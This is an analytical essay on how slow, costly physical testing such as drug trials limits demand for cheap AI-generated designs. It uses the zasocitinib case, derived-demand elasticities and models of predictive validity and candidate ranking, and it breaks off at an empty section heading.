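# Physical testing and execution as limits on demand for AI-generated designs

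## From a design to a working product: the stages and their costs

A design here means any proposal, such as a drug molecule, a crystal, a machine part or a business plan, that somebody must test or carry out before anyone knows its worth. Software, and lately artificial intelligence (AI) in particular, has made designs cheap to produce, but testing and building them still takes laboratories, patients, factories and years. That slow work may limit how many designs anyone has a use for. Drug development shows the stages from design to product most clearly, because regulators prescribe them and researchers have measured them.

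### One drug, from computer to regulator

Zasocitinib is a once-daily pill for plaque psoriasis, an immune disease that causes raised, scaly patches on the skin. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that relays inflammatory signals. The biotechnology company Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger began working on it together in 2016, according to Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor*. The difficulty was blocking TYK2 without also blocking three closely related enzymes that have almost the same binding site. Drugs that block those enzymes can harm the heart and cause clots.

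The design stage took place mostly on computers. In a first series, the team drew up 4,000 molecules that had passed rough filters, then scored each with free energy perturbation, a simulation that uses the physics of the atoms to estimate how tightly a molecule will bind. Although this is not generative AI, it also makes proposals cheap to produce and rank. The chemists picked 46 candidates (designs put forward for testing) to synthesise, or actually make. Nine met the project's criteria in the laboratory, a hit rate (the share of tested candidates that pass a given test) of about 20 per cent.

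The team then dropped the molecule it had been about to develop, because laboratory work at Bristol Myers Squibb had shown that a drug could block TYK2 selectively through a different part of the enzyme. It screened 2.4 million purchasable compounds by computer against the new site, developed one of the three families of hits, and had the molecule now called zasocitinib within two years of the switch. Over the whole project, the team put more than 13,000 compounds through the compute-intensive simulation. Extrapolations' *Selective TYK2 Inhibition*, an article by Schrödinger's own editorial team, says this work would have taken more than five years by experiment. That is a vendor's estimate, and nobody ran the slower project for comparison.

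Laboratory and animal tests come next. At a fixed concentration, the compound inhibited only one of 631 related enzymes by more than half. Even with such results, a developer must file animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information and a plan for each trial before giving the drug to people. The agency then has 30 days to review them, according to *Step 3*, a public guide from the US Food and Drug Administration.

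Phase I trials test how much of a drug the body tolerates, what the drug does in the body and what acute side effects it has. They usually take 20 to 100 people and several months. Nimbus tested zasocitinib in healthy volunteers, and their blood levels supported a plan for one pill a day (Nimbus Therapeutics, 2022). It also ran a 28-day study in 26 patients, who took one of three doses or a placebo. That study ended in April 2021. Nimbus reported no serious adverse events.

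Phase II looks for first evidence that the drug works, and for the right dose, in up to several hundred patients. Nimbus Therapeutics compared four doses with placebo in 259 people, measuring the share whose skin score had improved by at least 75 per cent after 12 weeks. The drug beat placebo on that measure, the company announced in November 2022. A month later the Japanese drug company Takeda agreed to buy the programme in a $6 billion deal, with $4 billion up front. The molecule was the one the chemists had chosen years before, but it now came with results from patients.

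Phase III has to show a benefit in a larger group, typically 300 to 3,000 people over one to four years. It also supplies most of the safety data, because rare side effects do not show up in small trials. The FDA expects two large controlled trials before a developer applies to sell a drug. For zasocitinib, these enrolled 693 and 1,108 adults in 21 countries and compared the pill with placebo and an older drug, according to Takeda's *Zasocitinib* (2025). More than half of those on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin by week 16. Takeda then ran a third trial, in 606 adults, against Bristol Myers Squibb's rival TYK2 drug. *EADV 2026* (Campbell, 2026) reported that 36.5 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, against 13.9 per cent on the rival.

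No regulator has yet approved Takeda's psoriasis drug. The FDA should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Review is partly physical work, since inspectors visit the trial sites and factories, and the FDA can delay approval if a plant is not ready. Execution comes only after approval. It means making, building or running a design at the scale at which people use it, which for a pill is production for pharmacies.

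If the decision comes on time, it will come eleven years after the two companies started and almost six years after the small patient study ended. The psoriasis programme has needed no new molecule since that study.

### Typical durations and costs

Zasocitinib has succeeded so far, but most drugs fail. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimated averages for each stage from FDA databases, negotiated trial contracts and published success rates covering 2000 to 2018. The costs are cash outlays in 2018 dollars.

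| Stage | People per trial | Months to next stage | Cost ($ million) | Share moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonclinical (before human trials) | none | 31.2 | 11.8 | 68.0% |
| Phase I | 51 | 16.6 | 7.1 | 60.2% |
| Phase II | 235 | 27.2 | 21.0 | 35.9% |
| Phase III | 630 | 25.9 | 89.3 | 65.5% |
| FDA review | none | 16.2 | 2.6 | 88.3% |

The months add up to 117, or just under ten years. Multiplying the shares in the last column gives 8.5 per cent, so about one drug in twelve that enters the nonclinical stage reaches the market. The FDA's public guide gives similar success rates for the first two phases but only 25 to 30 per cent for Phase III. It cites no data for that figure, so the estimate from Sertkaya and colleagues, which is based on published studies, is safer to use.

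An approved drug costs $172.7 million in cash on these figures, including about $41 million for studies after approval. That leaves out the failures. To count them, Sertkaya and colleagues divided the cost of each stage by the chance that a drug entering it ends up on the market:

expected cost of a stage = cost of the stage ÷ probability of approval from that stage

A drug entering Phase III has a 58 per cent chance of approval (0.655 × 0.883), so the $89.3 million spent on each drug at that stage becomes about $154 million per approved drug. A drug entering the nonclinical stage has an 8.5 per cent chance, so $11.8 million becomes about $139 million. Counting failures in this way at every stage raises the total to $515.8 million per approved drug. Adding an 11 per cent annual return on money tied up for years brings it to $879.3 million, with a 95 per cent interval of $417 million to $1.3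 billion. The average cost ranges from $379 million for anti-infective drugs to $1.76 billion for pain and anaesthesia drugs.

These figures put a rough ceiling on what cheaper design can save by itself. The nonclinical stage is only 6.8 per cent of the cash cost of a successful drug, but 40.2 per cent of the full cost, because so many drugs that enter it fail later and because its money is tied up longest. If software made that entire stage free and instant, about $526 million and seven years would remain. Free design alone would save less, since the stage also includes synthesis and animal tests. Nobody can say how much less, because Sertkaya and colleagues had no direct data on nonclinical spending and inferred it from an earlier study's ratio of nonclinical to clinical spending. The calculation also assumes that failure rates stay fixed. If better design meant that fewer drugs failed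 in Phase II, the saving could be far larger than this ceiling.

Nearly all the remaining time and money goes on physical tests, which are trials of a design in the world, such as a synthesis, an assay (a laboratory measurement of what a substance does), a clinical trial, a prototype of a machine part or a market launch for a business plan. Testing capacity is the number of physical tests of a given kind that people can run in a period. A chemistry group that can make and assay dozens of molecules in a few months may be able to afford only one Phase III programme in a decade, and spare capacity for making and assaying molecules does not relieve a shortage of capacity for Phase III trials.

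### Rebound and the Jevons paradox

When something becomes cheaper, people usually use more of it, which economists call a rebound. A rebound so large that total spending on the cheaper thing, or its total resource use, rises is called a Jevons paradox. The name comes from the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Suppose a company buys 1,000 designs a year at $100 each, for $100,000, and new software cuts the price to $10. If the company then buys 4,000 designs, its use quadruples but its bill falls to $40,000, which is a rebound but not a Jevons paradox. The paradox begins above 10,000 designs, where the bill passes the original $100,000. At 20,000 designs, the company spends $200,000.

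In design work, a rebound means that teams generate more designs when each one costs less. A Jevons paradox means that total spending on design rises, or that the total computing used for it does. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so a company might run ten times as many calculations as before and still spend less on them. Anyone who claims to see a Jevons paradox therefore needs to specify which total has risen. Neither total shows whether more drugs reach patients.

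### Four quantities and one question

Talk of an explosion in AI design tends to run together four different numbers. The TYK2 project shows how far apart they can lie:

- Designs generated. The first series had 4,000, and the later computer screen ran through 2.4 million existing compounds.
- Designs tested. The chemists made and assayed 46 from the first series. From the later work, one molecule has gone through all three phases of human trials.
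- Designs carried out. So far there are none. The team abandoned the first series, and zasocitinib is still waiting for approval.
- Computing spent on designing. This does not follow from the number of designs, because a team can run a quick check on millions of molecules or a long simulation on a few thousand. The TYK2 team did both.

The first number can rise sharply while the second and third stay the same, and the second can even fall. In slides, Schrödinger said a traditional drug design project makes and tests about 5,000 molecules over four to six years, while its own approach assesses billions by computer but makes fewer than 1,000, over one and a half to three years. The company is promoting its own product, and its figures cover only the work before human trials. If these figures are roughly right, software increased the number of designs considered in each project many thousands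 of times and cut laboratory tests by four fifths. Total testing across the industry could still rise if lower costs led companies to start many more projects.

If designing becomes nearly free while tests and construction stay slow and costly, how much more designing is worth paying for? Even a very cheap design uses some computing and some of a chemist's attention, so a company will stop paying for more designs once the next one would add less to the expected value of its tests than it costs to produce.

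One view is that physical testing limits demand for AI-generated designs because people want designs only for the sake of the finished product, which economists call derived demand. Once there are enough good candidates to fill the available tests, further designs are worth little. The other view is that AI loosens this limit because computed scores can predict real performance well enough to replace some tests (a property called predictive validity), while automation and reform make the remaining tests faster and cheaper.

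## How scarce testing limits the demand for designs

A baker needs both a flour mill and an oven to make bread, so the demand for them is joint, as Marshall noted in *Principles of Economics* (1890). A company that wants a new drug must likewise pay for both designs and tests, so the cost and supply of tests affect how many designs it will buy.

### One test for every design

Suppose each finished product needs exactly one design and one test. If only one candidate in twelve succeeds, each product needs twelve of each, and the algebra stays the same. Economists measure responses of this kind with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another, usually a price, changes by one per cent. Three numbers matter here:

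- s is design's share of the total cost of a product.
- η (eta) is the elasticity of demand for the finished product: how many per cent more people buy when its price falls by 1 per cent.
- e is the elasticity of supply of tests: how many per cent more tests become available when the price of a test rises by 1 per cent.

Now let designs become 1 per cent cheaper. If nothing else changed, the product would cost s per cent less and people would buy sη per cent more of it. But extra products need extra tests. To get x per cent more tests, buyers must pay x/e per cent more for each one, which pushes the product's price back up by (1 − s)x/e per cent. Output therefore grows by x per cent, where

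x = η[s − (1 − s)x/e]

The number of designs grows in step with output, so solving for x gives the elasticity of demand for designs:

elasticity of demand for designs = sηe ÷ [e + η(1 − s)]

If s = 0.05, η = 2 and laboratories can supply any number of tests at the going price, then e is infinite and the elasticity of demand for designs is sη, or 0.10. A 10 per cent cut in the price of designs then raises the number of designs by about 1 per cent. If e is 0.5, the elasticity drops to 0.02. Total spending on designs rises as their price falls, a Jevons paradox, only if the elasticity is above 1, because only then does the number of designs rise faster than the price falls.

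Making design completely free changes the results little. The product's cost falls by 5 per cent, and if tests are in elastic supply, output rises by about 11 per cent. With e = 0.5, output rises by only 2 per cent, because buyers bid up the price of tests by about 4 per cent. Roughly four fifths of the saving then goes to the owners of the laboratories and trial sites.

These values are illustrative, and design's share of cost (s) could be larger. But even if s is 0.40, roughly the whole nonclinical stage's share of the full cost of a drug, the elasticity of demand for designs is only 0.80 if the supply of tests is elastic, and 0.24 if the elasticity of that supply (e) is 0.5.

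### When extra designs can replace tests

This argument is weakest in assuming one test per design, because a team can produce extra designs and test only those it judges best. If it chooses well, more of its tests succeed and it needs fewer tests per product, so the extra designs partly replace tests.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Here it measures how many per cent the ratio of designs to tests rises when designs become 1 per cent cheaper relative to tests. The British economist John Hicks put it into Marshall's framework in the 1930s, and the result is the Hicks–Marshall formula:

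elasticity of demand for designs = [σ(η + e) + se(η − σ)] ÷ [η + e − s(η − σ)]

Setting σ to zero gives the earlier formula. When the supply of tests is elastic, the expression simplifies to (1 − s)σ + sη, a weighted average of σ and η. If design is 5 per cent of the cost, σ has 95 per cent of the weight. The table still uses s = 0.05 and η = 2.

| Substitution between designs and tests (σ) | Tests in elastic supply | Tests hard to add (e = 0.5) |
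|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With σ = 1, the elasticity is just above 1, even when tests are hard to add. Suppose the price of a design falls by 90 per cent and tests are in elastic supply. With σ = 0, the number of designs rises by 10 per cent and spending on them falls by 89 per cent. With σ = 1, the company buys eleven times as many designs and spends 12 per cent more on them, which is a small Jevons paradox. The main disagreement is therefore about σ, and anyone who thinks that scarce tests cap the demand for designs must believe that σ is well below 1.

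The formula is reliable only for small price changes, because s changes as prices change. Pemberton (1989), in *Marshall's Rules for Derived Demand*, showed that the usual rules drawn from it hold only in special cases, such as when σ equals 1 and cost shares stay constant. According to *The elasticity of derived demand, factor substitution, and product demand* (Chirinko and Mallick, 2011), Hicks's derivation made a related error by treating cost shares as independent of σ. If σ is below 1, design's share of cost shrinks as designs get cheaper, so each further price cut has less effect than the one before.

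The value of σ also probably changes as designs multiply. Going from one design per test to ten gives a chemist a real choice, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 may add little. How much the extra designs help depends largely on how well the scores used to choose among them predict test results.

### Queues and discarded candidates

Suppose a research group produces 150 candidates a year and can test 100. The queue grows by 50 a year, so after ten years 500 candidates are waiting. If the group tests them in order of arrival, a new one must wait five years. If AI raises production to 1,500 a year, a queue that starts empty reaches 1,400 within a year, which would take fourteen years to test.

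Groups that can rank their candidates, even roughly, have little reason to work like this. They do better by testing the 100 most promising each year and dropping the rest. A dropped candidate is unlikely to be chosen the following year, since it already ranked below 100 others and would have to compete with 150 new ones. It also loses value with age as patents run down and rivals get ahead. The TYK2 chemists took this approach, making only 46 of their first 4,000 molecules.

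A shortage of tests therefore usually shows up as a fall in the share of candidates tested. In the example, 100 tests cover two in three of 150 candidates but only one in fifteen of 1,500. The extra candidates may still have value, because the best 100 of 1,500 could be better than the best 100 of 150. But if the ranking is no better than chance, the extra 1,350 add no value.

### Weitzman's limit on growth

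Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) makes a similar argument about whole economies. It treats new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as an agricultural research station creates new plants by crossing existing varieties. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of varieties. Ten varieties give 45 possible pairs, 100 give 4,950, and 1,000 give 499,500. Somebody has to grow each cross to find out whether it is any good, and the station's fields do not expand as fast as the number of possible crosses.

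Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by generating ideas than by processing an abundance of them into usable form. On this view, ideas were already plentiful in 1998, and AI that only generates more of them would add to a surplus.

James, Kotak and Tsomocos (2023), in *Ideas, Idea Processing, and TFP Growth in the US*, tried to check this against American history. In their model, innovation equals the supply of ideas or the capacity to process them, whichever is smaller, which is the fixed-proportions case applied to a country. They could not observe either quantity directly, so they inferred the level of innovation from the share returns of companies listed in New York between 1850 and 2019. Their model implies that these returns vary less when more firms take on long, innovative projects.

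James and colleagues' measure of innovation stayed flat through the second industrial revolution of 1870 to 1900, which brought a wave of new ideas. If ideas had been the limit, innovation should have risen. It rose after the financial reforms of the 1930s and 1940s but had fallen back by 1980, and productivity growth followed the same path. James and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. It is also weak evidence about testing, because "processing capacity" in their model means firms' willingness to back long projects, which depends on how well financial markets work.

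### Ranking candidates and knowing when to stop

Weitzman also wrote a classic paper on how to search among uncertain options, and three economists have adapted it to AI. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, start with a huge set of possible designs and some way of predicting which will work, such as a theory, a chemist's intuition or an AI model. The prediction gives each design a probability of success, q. A success pays 1 and a test costs c, so c = 0.05 means that a test costs a twentieth of what a success is worth. The best strategy has three steps:

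1. Rank the designs from the highest q to the lowest.
2. Test down the list as long as q is at least as large as c.
3. Stop at the first success, or when q falls below c.

The basic version assumes that one success is enough, that all successes are equally valuable, that a bad design never passes the test, and that nobody else is competing for the same reward.

In this model, if software cheaply generates a million more designs but every one has a q below c, the company will not test any of them. New designs help only if some of them rank near the top of the list and the company can tell which ones. For this reason, Agrawal and colleagues study AI as a better way of ranking designs.

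Better ranking raises q for the designs at the top and lowers it for most of the others. This can increase or decrease the largest number of tests worth running. The table shows both cases, using invented probabilities and c = 0.05.

| Prediction | q of the top designs, in order | Most tests worth running | Average number run | Chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.08, 0.07, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 | 4 | 3.6 | 24% |
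| Better: a few designs stand out | 0.30, 0.16, 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 | 2 | 1.7 | 41% |
| Better: many designs improve | 0.30, 0.20, 0.12, 0.09, 0.07, 0.05, 0.03 | 6 | 3.6 | 60% |

The group gains in both cases. When a few designs stand out, it runs about half as many tests. When many designs improve, it runs about as many tests as before and succeeds far more often.

Better prediction could reduce testing overall. In a simpler case, every design on a list has the same hit rate, q, and a group needs an average of 1/q tests for each success. That is 50 tests when q is 0.02 and 10 when q is 0.10. If a test costs 0.01, the project is worth doing at either hit rate, and better prediction cuts the number of tests it uses by four fifths.

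When each test costs c = 0.05, cutting the number of tests a project needs from fifty to ten raises demand for tests instead of lowering it. Fifty tests would cost 2.5 for a prize of 1, so nobody would start the project. Ten tests cost 0.5, so the project goes ahead and uses ten tests rather than none. Total testing grows only if enough new projects become worthwhile. Every 100 projects already under way used to need 5,000 tests and now need 1,000, so another 400 projects would have to start to bring testing back to its previous level.

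*Superhuman Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2022), an earlier paper by the same economists, explains when each effect is likely to be larger. It depends on whether successes add to one another or make one another redundant. Several drugs for the same target may each sell to a different group of patients, in which case better prediction leads to at least as many tests as before. If the company needs only one drug that works, the number of tests can fall.

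Agrawal and colleagues also add a cheaper screen between the prediction and the final test, such as an assay before a trial. A company drops any candidate that fails the screen. It is then worth putting a candidate into the screen only if its probability of success is at least

(c₁ + yc₂) ÷ [(1 − x)(1 − c₂) + yc₂]

Here c₁ is the cost of the screen and c₂ the cost of the final test. The screen wrongly rejects a share x of the good candidates and wrongly passes a share y of the bad ones. If the screen costs 0.01, the final test costs 0.20 and both error rates are 10 per cent, the threshold is 4 per cent. If x rises to 30 per cent and y to 40 per cent, the threshold rises to 14 per cent and fewer candidates are worth entering. A poor assay midway through the pipeline can therefore reduce the demand for designs at the start.

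Expensive tests can also lower or raise the demand for AI. When each additional success adds value, they reduce the gain from better prediction, because a company will test few candidates however well it ranks them. They can increase the gain when better ranking lets the company run fewer tests, because each test avoided saves more money.

### Fast tests and slow tests

How long a test takes also affects how many designs a company wants. Suppose each design has a 10% chance of working (q = 0.10) and each test costs c = 0.05. A company that tests one design at a time can stop as soon as one works, but a company that must choose all its candidates at the start pays for every test, even if an early one succeeds. According to the 2023 model from Agrawal and colleagues, a company choosing in advance should add another candidate only if the chance that all the earlier ones fail, multiplied by q,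 is at least c. With these numbers, it should choose seven candidates.

Testing designs one at a time is better if delay doesn't matter. Suppose instead that money loses 10 per cent of its value for each year of delay. If a test takes a month, the formulas give an expected profit of 0.46 for testing in sequence and 0.17 for testing seven designs at once. If a test takes five years, the expected profit is 0.06 for testing in sequence and 0.10 for testing seven at once. The group then wants seven designs and has no use for an eighth of the same quality, however little it costs.

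Agrawal and colleagues expect innovators to settle into running either slow tests in parallel or fast tests in sequence. With fast testing, each result can also improve the prediction before the next choice. Self-driving laboratories, where software chooses the experiments and robots run them, are based on this idea. But switching to fast tests takes investment and reorganisation, and a field can get stuck with slow tests even when everyone would gain from faster ones.

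### Whether better prediction brings more testing capacity

The argument so far has mostly taken testing capacity as given. Agrawal and colleagues argue that AI will help expand it. When a laboratory receives better candidates, more of its tests succeed, so building more laboratories becomes more worthwhile. More testing then makes better prediction more valuable, which attracts more investment in AI. They compare this process to a flywheel and warn that it may not start without government help.

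A higher hit rate, q, can justify building more laboratories. If a successful test is worth 1, the average return per test is 0.02 when q is 0.02 and 0.10 when q is 0.10. If a new laboratory costs 0.05 for each test it can run, nobody will build it at the lower hit rate, but somebody may at the higher one.

Better prediction raises the total demand for tests only if η, the price elasticity of demand for finished products, is above 1. Suppose better prediction means that each success needs a fifth as many tests. If we ignore design costs and tests can be supplied at a constant price, the cost of a success falls by 80 per cent. With η = 2, people then buy 25 times as many finished products, which takes five times as many tests as before. With η = 0.5, they buy only 2.2 times as many, and the number of tests falls by more than half. The 25-fold increase is illustrative, since η is unlikely to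 stay constant over such a large price change, but the threshold of 1 does not depend on the size of the change.

Scarce testing capacity weakens the effect but does not remove it. With η = 2 and e = 0.5, the number of tests rises by 38 per cent, their price almost doubles and the number of finished products still rises nearly sevenfold. The higher price gives investors a reason to build more capacity, though how well this works depends on what is scarce. They can buy robots and instruments fairly quickly, but they cannot so easily find more patients with a rare disease.

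These gains come from candidates that fail less often. Extra testing capacity would not have the same effect on the demand for designs. In the fixed-proportions example, even an unlimited supply of tests at a constant price raised the elasticity only to 0.10.

A little evidence suggests that investment in testing follows better prediction. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, cite a 2024 study by Cavalli on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. After AlphaFold was introduced, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to validate and interpret its predictions. This fits the flywheel, but it concerns only one tool, and hiring biologists is much easier than finding patients for a trial.

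The same paper sets out a model of research in four stages:

successful new designs per scientist = α × βA × γ × δ

In this equation, α is the chance that a team finds a question worth asking in a given period, and βA is its chance of finding a promising idea, which grows with the stock of existing ideas, A. γ is the chance that a test of an AI-generated design succeeds, which reflects the quality of the design, and δ is the number of tests a scientist can run in the period.

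Because the terms multiply, doubling γ doubles output even if testing gets no faster. This is more encouraging than the model used by James and colleagues, in which improving anything except the scarcer input achieves nothing. But γ is a hit rate, so it cannot exceed 1, and a team that starts at 0.02 can improve at most fiftyfold. The number of designs does not appear in the equation at all. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that each team has enough scientists to run every test it needs, which removes a shortage of testing capacity before the calculation begins. (Some growth models go the other way and let the slowest task limit output.)

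Testing limits some fields more than others. In materials science, AI has made design easier, but physical synthesis still limits how fast work can proceed. Clinical testing may do the same in medicine. Machine learning is at the other extreme, because researchers can test a design by running code and may run thousands of experiments in a day.

### Sharing out the tests

If tests stay scarce, somebody has to decide which designs get them. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect this choice to become a central problem for AI-driven science. They work at Google DeepMind, which builds AI systems for science. They think the cost of generating another hypothesis is approaching zero, but the cost of physically testing it will probably not fall much without major investment in laboratories. Without reform, they write, automated ideas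 will "merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench".

Scarce testing will probably not limit every field equally. Plant breeders must wait at least one growing season to learn whether a new crop resists drought, and physicists may need a machine that takes years to build. Genome sequencing, however, has become cheaper by several orders of magnitude.

A computer can automatically check a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. AI has advanced quickly in mathematics, and in 2026 it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That took a large number of AI agents running on the most advanced models, at considerable expense. This suggests that demand for computing can be very large where results are easy to check, as one would expect if testing limits demand elsewhere.

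Tomašev and colleagues propose a market in ideas for fields where tests remain scarce. An AI agent would register a hypothesis, and other agents would bet on whether it was sound and practical. A laboratory could then license the idea and test it, and the agent that registered it would earn a royalty if the test succeeded. The betting would in effect be another way to rank candidates before anyone pays for an experiment.

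Ordinary auctions can waste laboratory time, because one experiment may require several things at once. An agent might win time on a spectrometer (an instrument for analysing materials) but fail to buy the chemicals it needs for the experiment. Tomašev and colleagues suggest combinatorial auctions, in which an agent bids for the whole package and gets either everything or nothing.

Agents would also pay laboratories to share the results of failed experiments. Before booking a test, an agent could check a registry for similar experiments and pay to see their results. Each repeat avoided would let a laboratory test another candidate without building new facilities. Some repetition is still useful, since an experiment can fail because of a contaminated sample or a faulty instrument.

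Tomašev and colleagues describe many ways the proposed scheme could go wrong. One operator could pose as thousands of agents to promote an idea, and a dishonest laboratory could invent results to release a payment. Markets would also favour research that brings quick returns over basic science and work on diseases that mainly affect poor countries. Tomašev and colleagues want public funding and subsidies to correct for this.

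Even a well-run auction would not create more tests in the short run. It could direct the existing tests to better candidates, and high prices might encourage someone to add testing capacity. It might also increase spending on AI while the number of tests stayed the same, because agents competing for 100 places would have reason to use more computing to choose their own candidates and judge everyone else's.

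## How far a computed prediction can replace a physical test

Extra candidates help a laboratory only if it can pick out the better ones before testing. It usually does this with a score, such as a simulated binding strength, an AI model's output or a chemist's opinion. How much the score helps depends on its predictive validity, which is its correlation (ρ, or rho) with how well candidates perform in their intended use. A score with ρ = 1 ranks every candidate correctly, while one with ρ = 0 is no better than choosing at random.

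### Scores, thresholds and false positives

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, modelled how ρ affects drug research, partly to explain why new drugs had become so much more expensive to find while the tools for finding them got cheaper. Their model has four parts:

1. Every candidate has a score and a true worth, such as how well it would treat patients. Both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) across the candidates, and the correlation between them is ρ.
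2. The company takes forward every candidate whose score is above a threshold. A threshold 2.32 standard deviations above the average lets through one candidate in 100, and a threshold of 3.09 lets through one in 1,000. A company therefore needs more candidates to apply a stricter threshold.
3. A second threshold, for true worth, separates the candidates that would succeed from those that would fail.
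4. A candidate above both thresholds is a true positive. One with a high score but too little worth is a false positive. The hit rate here is the share of true positives among the candidates taken forward.

Drug research repeats this selection at several stages. If A candidates would succeed and U would not, the ratio of good to bad candidates after three stages is

good ÷ bad = (A ÷ U) × (T₁ ÷ F₁) × (T₂ ÷ F₂) × (T₃ ÷ F₃)

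where T is the share of good candidates that a stage lets through and F is the share of bad ones. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is good, and each stage lets through half of the good candidates and 5 per cent of the bad. Each stage then improves the ratio tenfold, from about 1:1,000 at the start to 1:1 at the end, though only one good candidate in eight survives. If the first stage instead lets through 25 per cent of the bad candidates, the final ratio is only 1:5.

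Scannell and Bosley found that when good candidates are rare, raising ρ by 0.1 often improves the hit rate more than screening ten times as many candidates, and can improve it more than screening 100 times as many. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, a 2022 follow-up by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, gives an example in which one candidate in 1,000 is good and the company takes forward the top-ranked candidate from every 10,000. Raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the hit rate, from 5 to 10 per cent. With ρ still at 0.4, the company would have to screen about 40 times as many candidates to double it. In a more extreme case, the top-ranked of 200 molecules when ρ is 0.8 is more likely to work in people than the top-ranked of 10 million when ρ is 0.2.

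Extra screening does little when ρ is very low but can help a great deal when ρ is high, so better prediction can make additional designs more valuable.

Adding screening steps helps less than improving the score. In one of the 2016 simulations, a tenth of all candidates are good and each step lets through the top tenth. With a single step at ρ = 0.9, the company screens 14 candidates for each good one it finds. With three steps at ρ = 0.6, it screens 70 and still has a lower hit rate. A second score can reduce the hit rate if it correlates strongly with the first but only weakly with the candidates' true quality. Two AI models trained on the same laboratory data could easily have this problem.

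The model assumes that fewer than about one candidate in ten would succeed, so it suits early research better than late clinical trials. It also assumes that ρ is the same for ordinary and exceptional candidates, though Scannell and Bosley usually got similar results with other distributions. Hardly anyone can measure ρ for a real drug programme, because companies do not give patients the candidates that scored badly. The lead author has a commercial interest in the argument because he sells consulting services to firms that market disease models, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

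### Ten times as many candidates, or a better score

A simpler calculation uses selection intensity, which is how many standard deviations the average score of the candidates chosen for testing lies above the average of all candidates. In the normal model, a candidate whose score is one standard deviation above average is, on average, ρ standard deviations above average in worth. The expected worth of the chosen candidates, in standard deviations above average, is therefore ρ times the selection intensity.

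| Share of candidates tested | Selection intensity | Expected worth, ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.755 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| 1% | 2.665 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 2.13 |
| 0.1% | 3.367 | 1.01 | 1.35 | 2.69 |
| 0.01% | 3.958 | 1.19 | 1.58 | 3.17 |

If a laboratory can run 100 tests, has 10,000 candidates and ρ is 0.3, increasing the number of candidates to 100,000 raises the expected worth of those it tests by 0.21 standard deviations. Keeping the original 10,000 and raising ρ to 0.4 instead adds 0.27. With ρ still at 0.3, the laboratory would need about 200,000 candidates to get the same gain.

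These returns diminish, but they do not put a fixed cap on the demand for designs. Suppose the laboratory can run n tests, and each standard deviation of worth in a tested candidate is worth V in money. It should keep buying designs until the next one costs more than it adds. At that point,

total spending on designs = n × V × ρ × (i − t)

where i is the selection intensity and t is the score threshold. As the share tested falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, i − t falls from 0.339 to 0.277. The laboratory will therefore go from 10,000 designs to 100,000 if their price falls by about 92 per cent, and its spending on designs will drop by 18 per cent. The elasticity of demand is about 0.9, so the rebound is large but just too small for a Jevons paradox. With one design for every test, by contrast, the elasticity was 0.10 or less when design made up 5 per cent of the cost.

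Spending on designs also rises with ρ. At a given price, doubling ρ nearly doubles the number of designs worth buying.

### When a few designs are worth far more than the rest

If design quality follows a normal distribution, exceptional designs are very rare and only moderately better than good ones. With a fatter-tailed distribution, a few designs are worth many times more than the rest. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, calculated how quickly the best of many random draws improves under different distributions. After K draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K whatever the distribution, but the likely size of the improvement depends on the tail.

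The table shows the value that only one design in N exceeds, which roughly approximates the value of the best of N designs. Each row has its own unit, so only the growth along each row can be compared between rows.

| Distribution of worth | How the best of N grows, roughly | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | √(2 ln N) | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Exponential | ln N | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
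| Lognormal | exp(√(2 ln N)) | 10 | 41 | 116 |
| Pareto, β = 2 | N^(1/β) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a design is worth more than x is x^(−β), so a lower β means a fatter tail. With β = 2, 100 times as many designs make the best one ten times as valuable. If a company could recognise the best designs perfectly, its elasticity of demand for designs would be β ÷ (β − 1), or 2 in this case. A 90 per cent price cut would lead it to buy 100 times as many designs and spend ten times as much on them, which is a Jevons paradox. If the designs' worth were exponentially distributed instead, the elasticity would be exactly 1 and spending would not change.

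Perfect recognition is a very strong condition. Each draw that Jones counts is a recipe researchers have already evaluated, so they know how good it is. He follows Weitzman in treating the number of possible recipes as practically infinite and evaluation as the limit. When Paul Romer presented calculations of the vast number of possible combinations, the economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of them weren't "like chicken ice cream", meaning possible but not worth making.

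If a company generates a million designs and tests 100 at random, the best one it tests is worth about 10 in the Pareto example, while the best of the million is worth about 1,000. Random selection has a one in 10,000 chance of including that top design, which adds only 0.1 to the expected value. A score that gave it a 5 per cent chance of being tested would add 50. With a fat-tailed distribution, even a weak ability to recognise the best designs can be valuable. But exceptional designs may also be the hardest to recognise, because the past results used to fit the score include few of them.

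Whether value has such a tail depends on the field. The returns to online product experiments may have one, for example, but many measured properties of molecules have a natural upper limit.

### Errors at the top of the list

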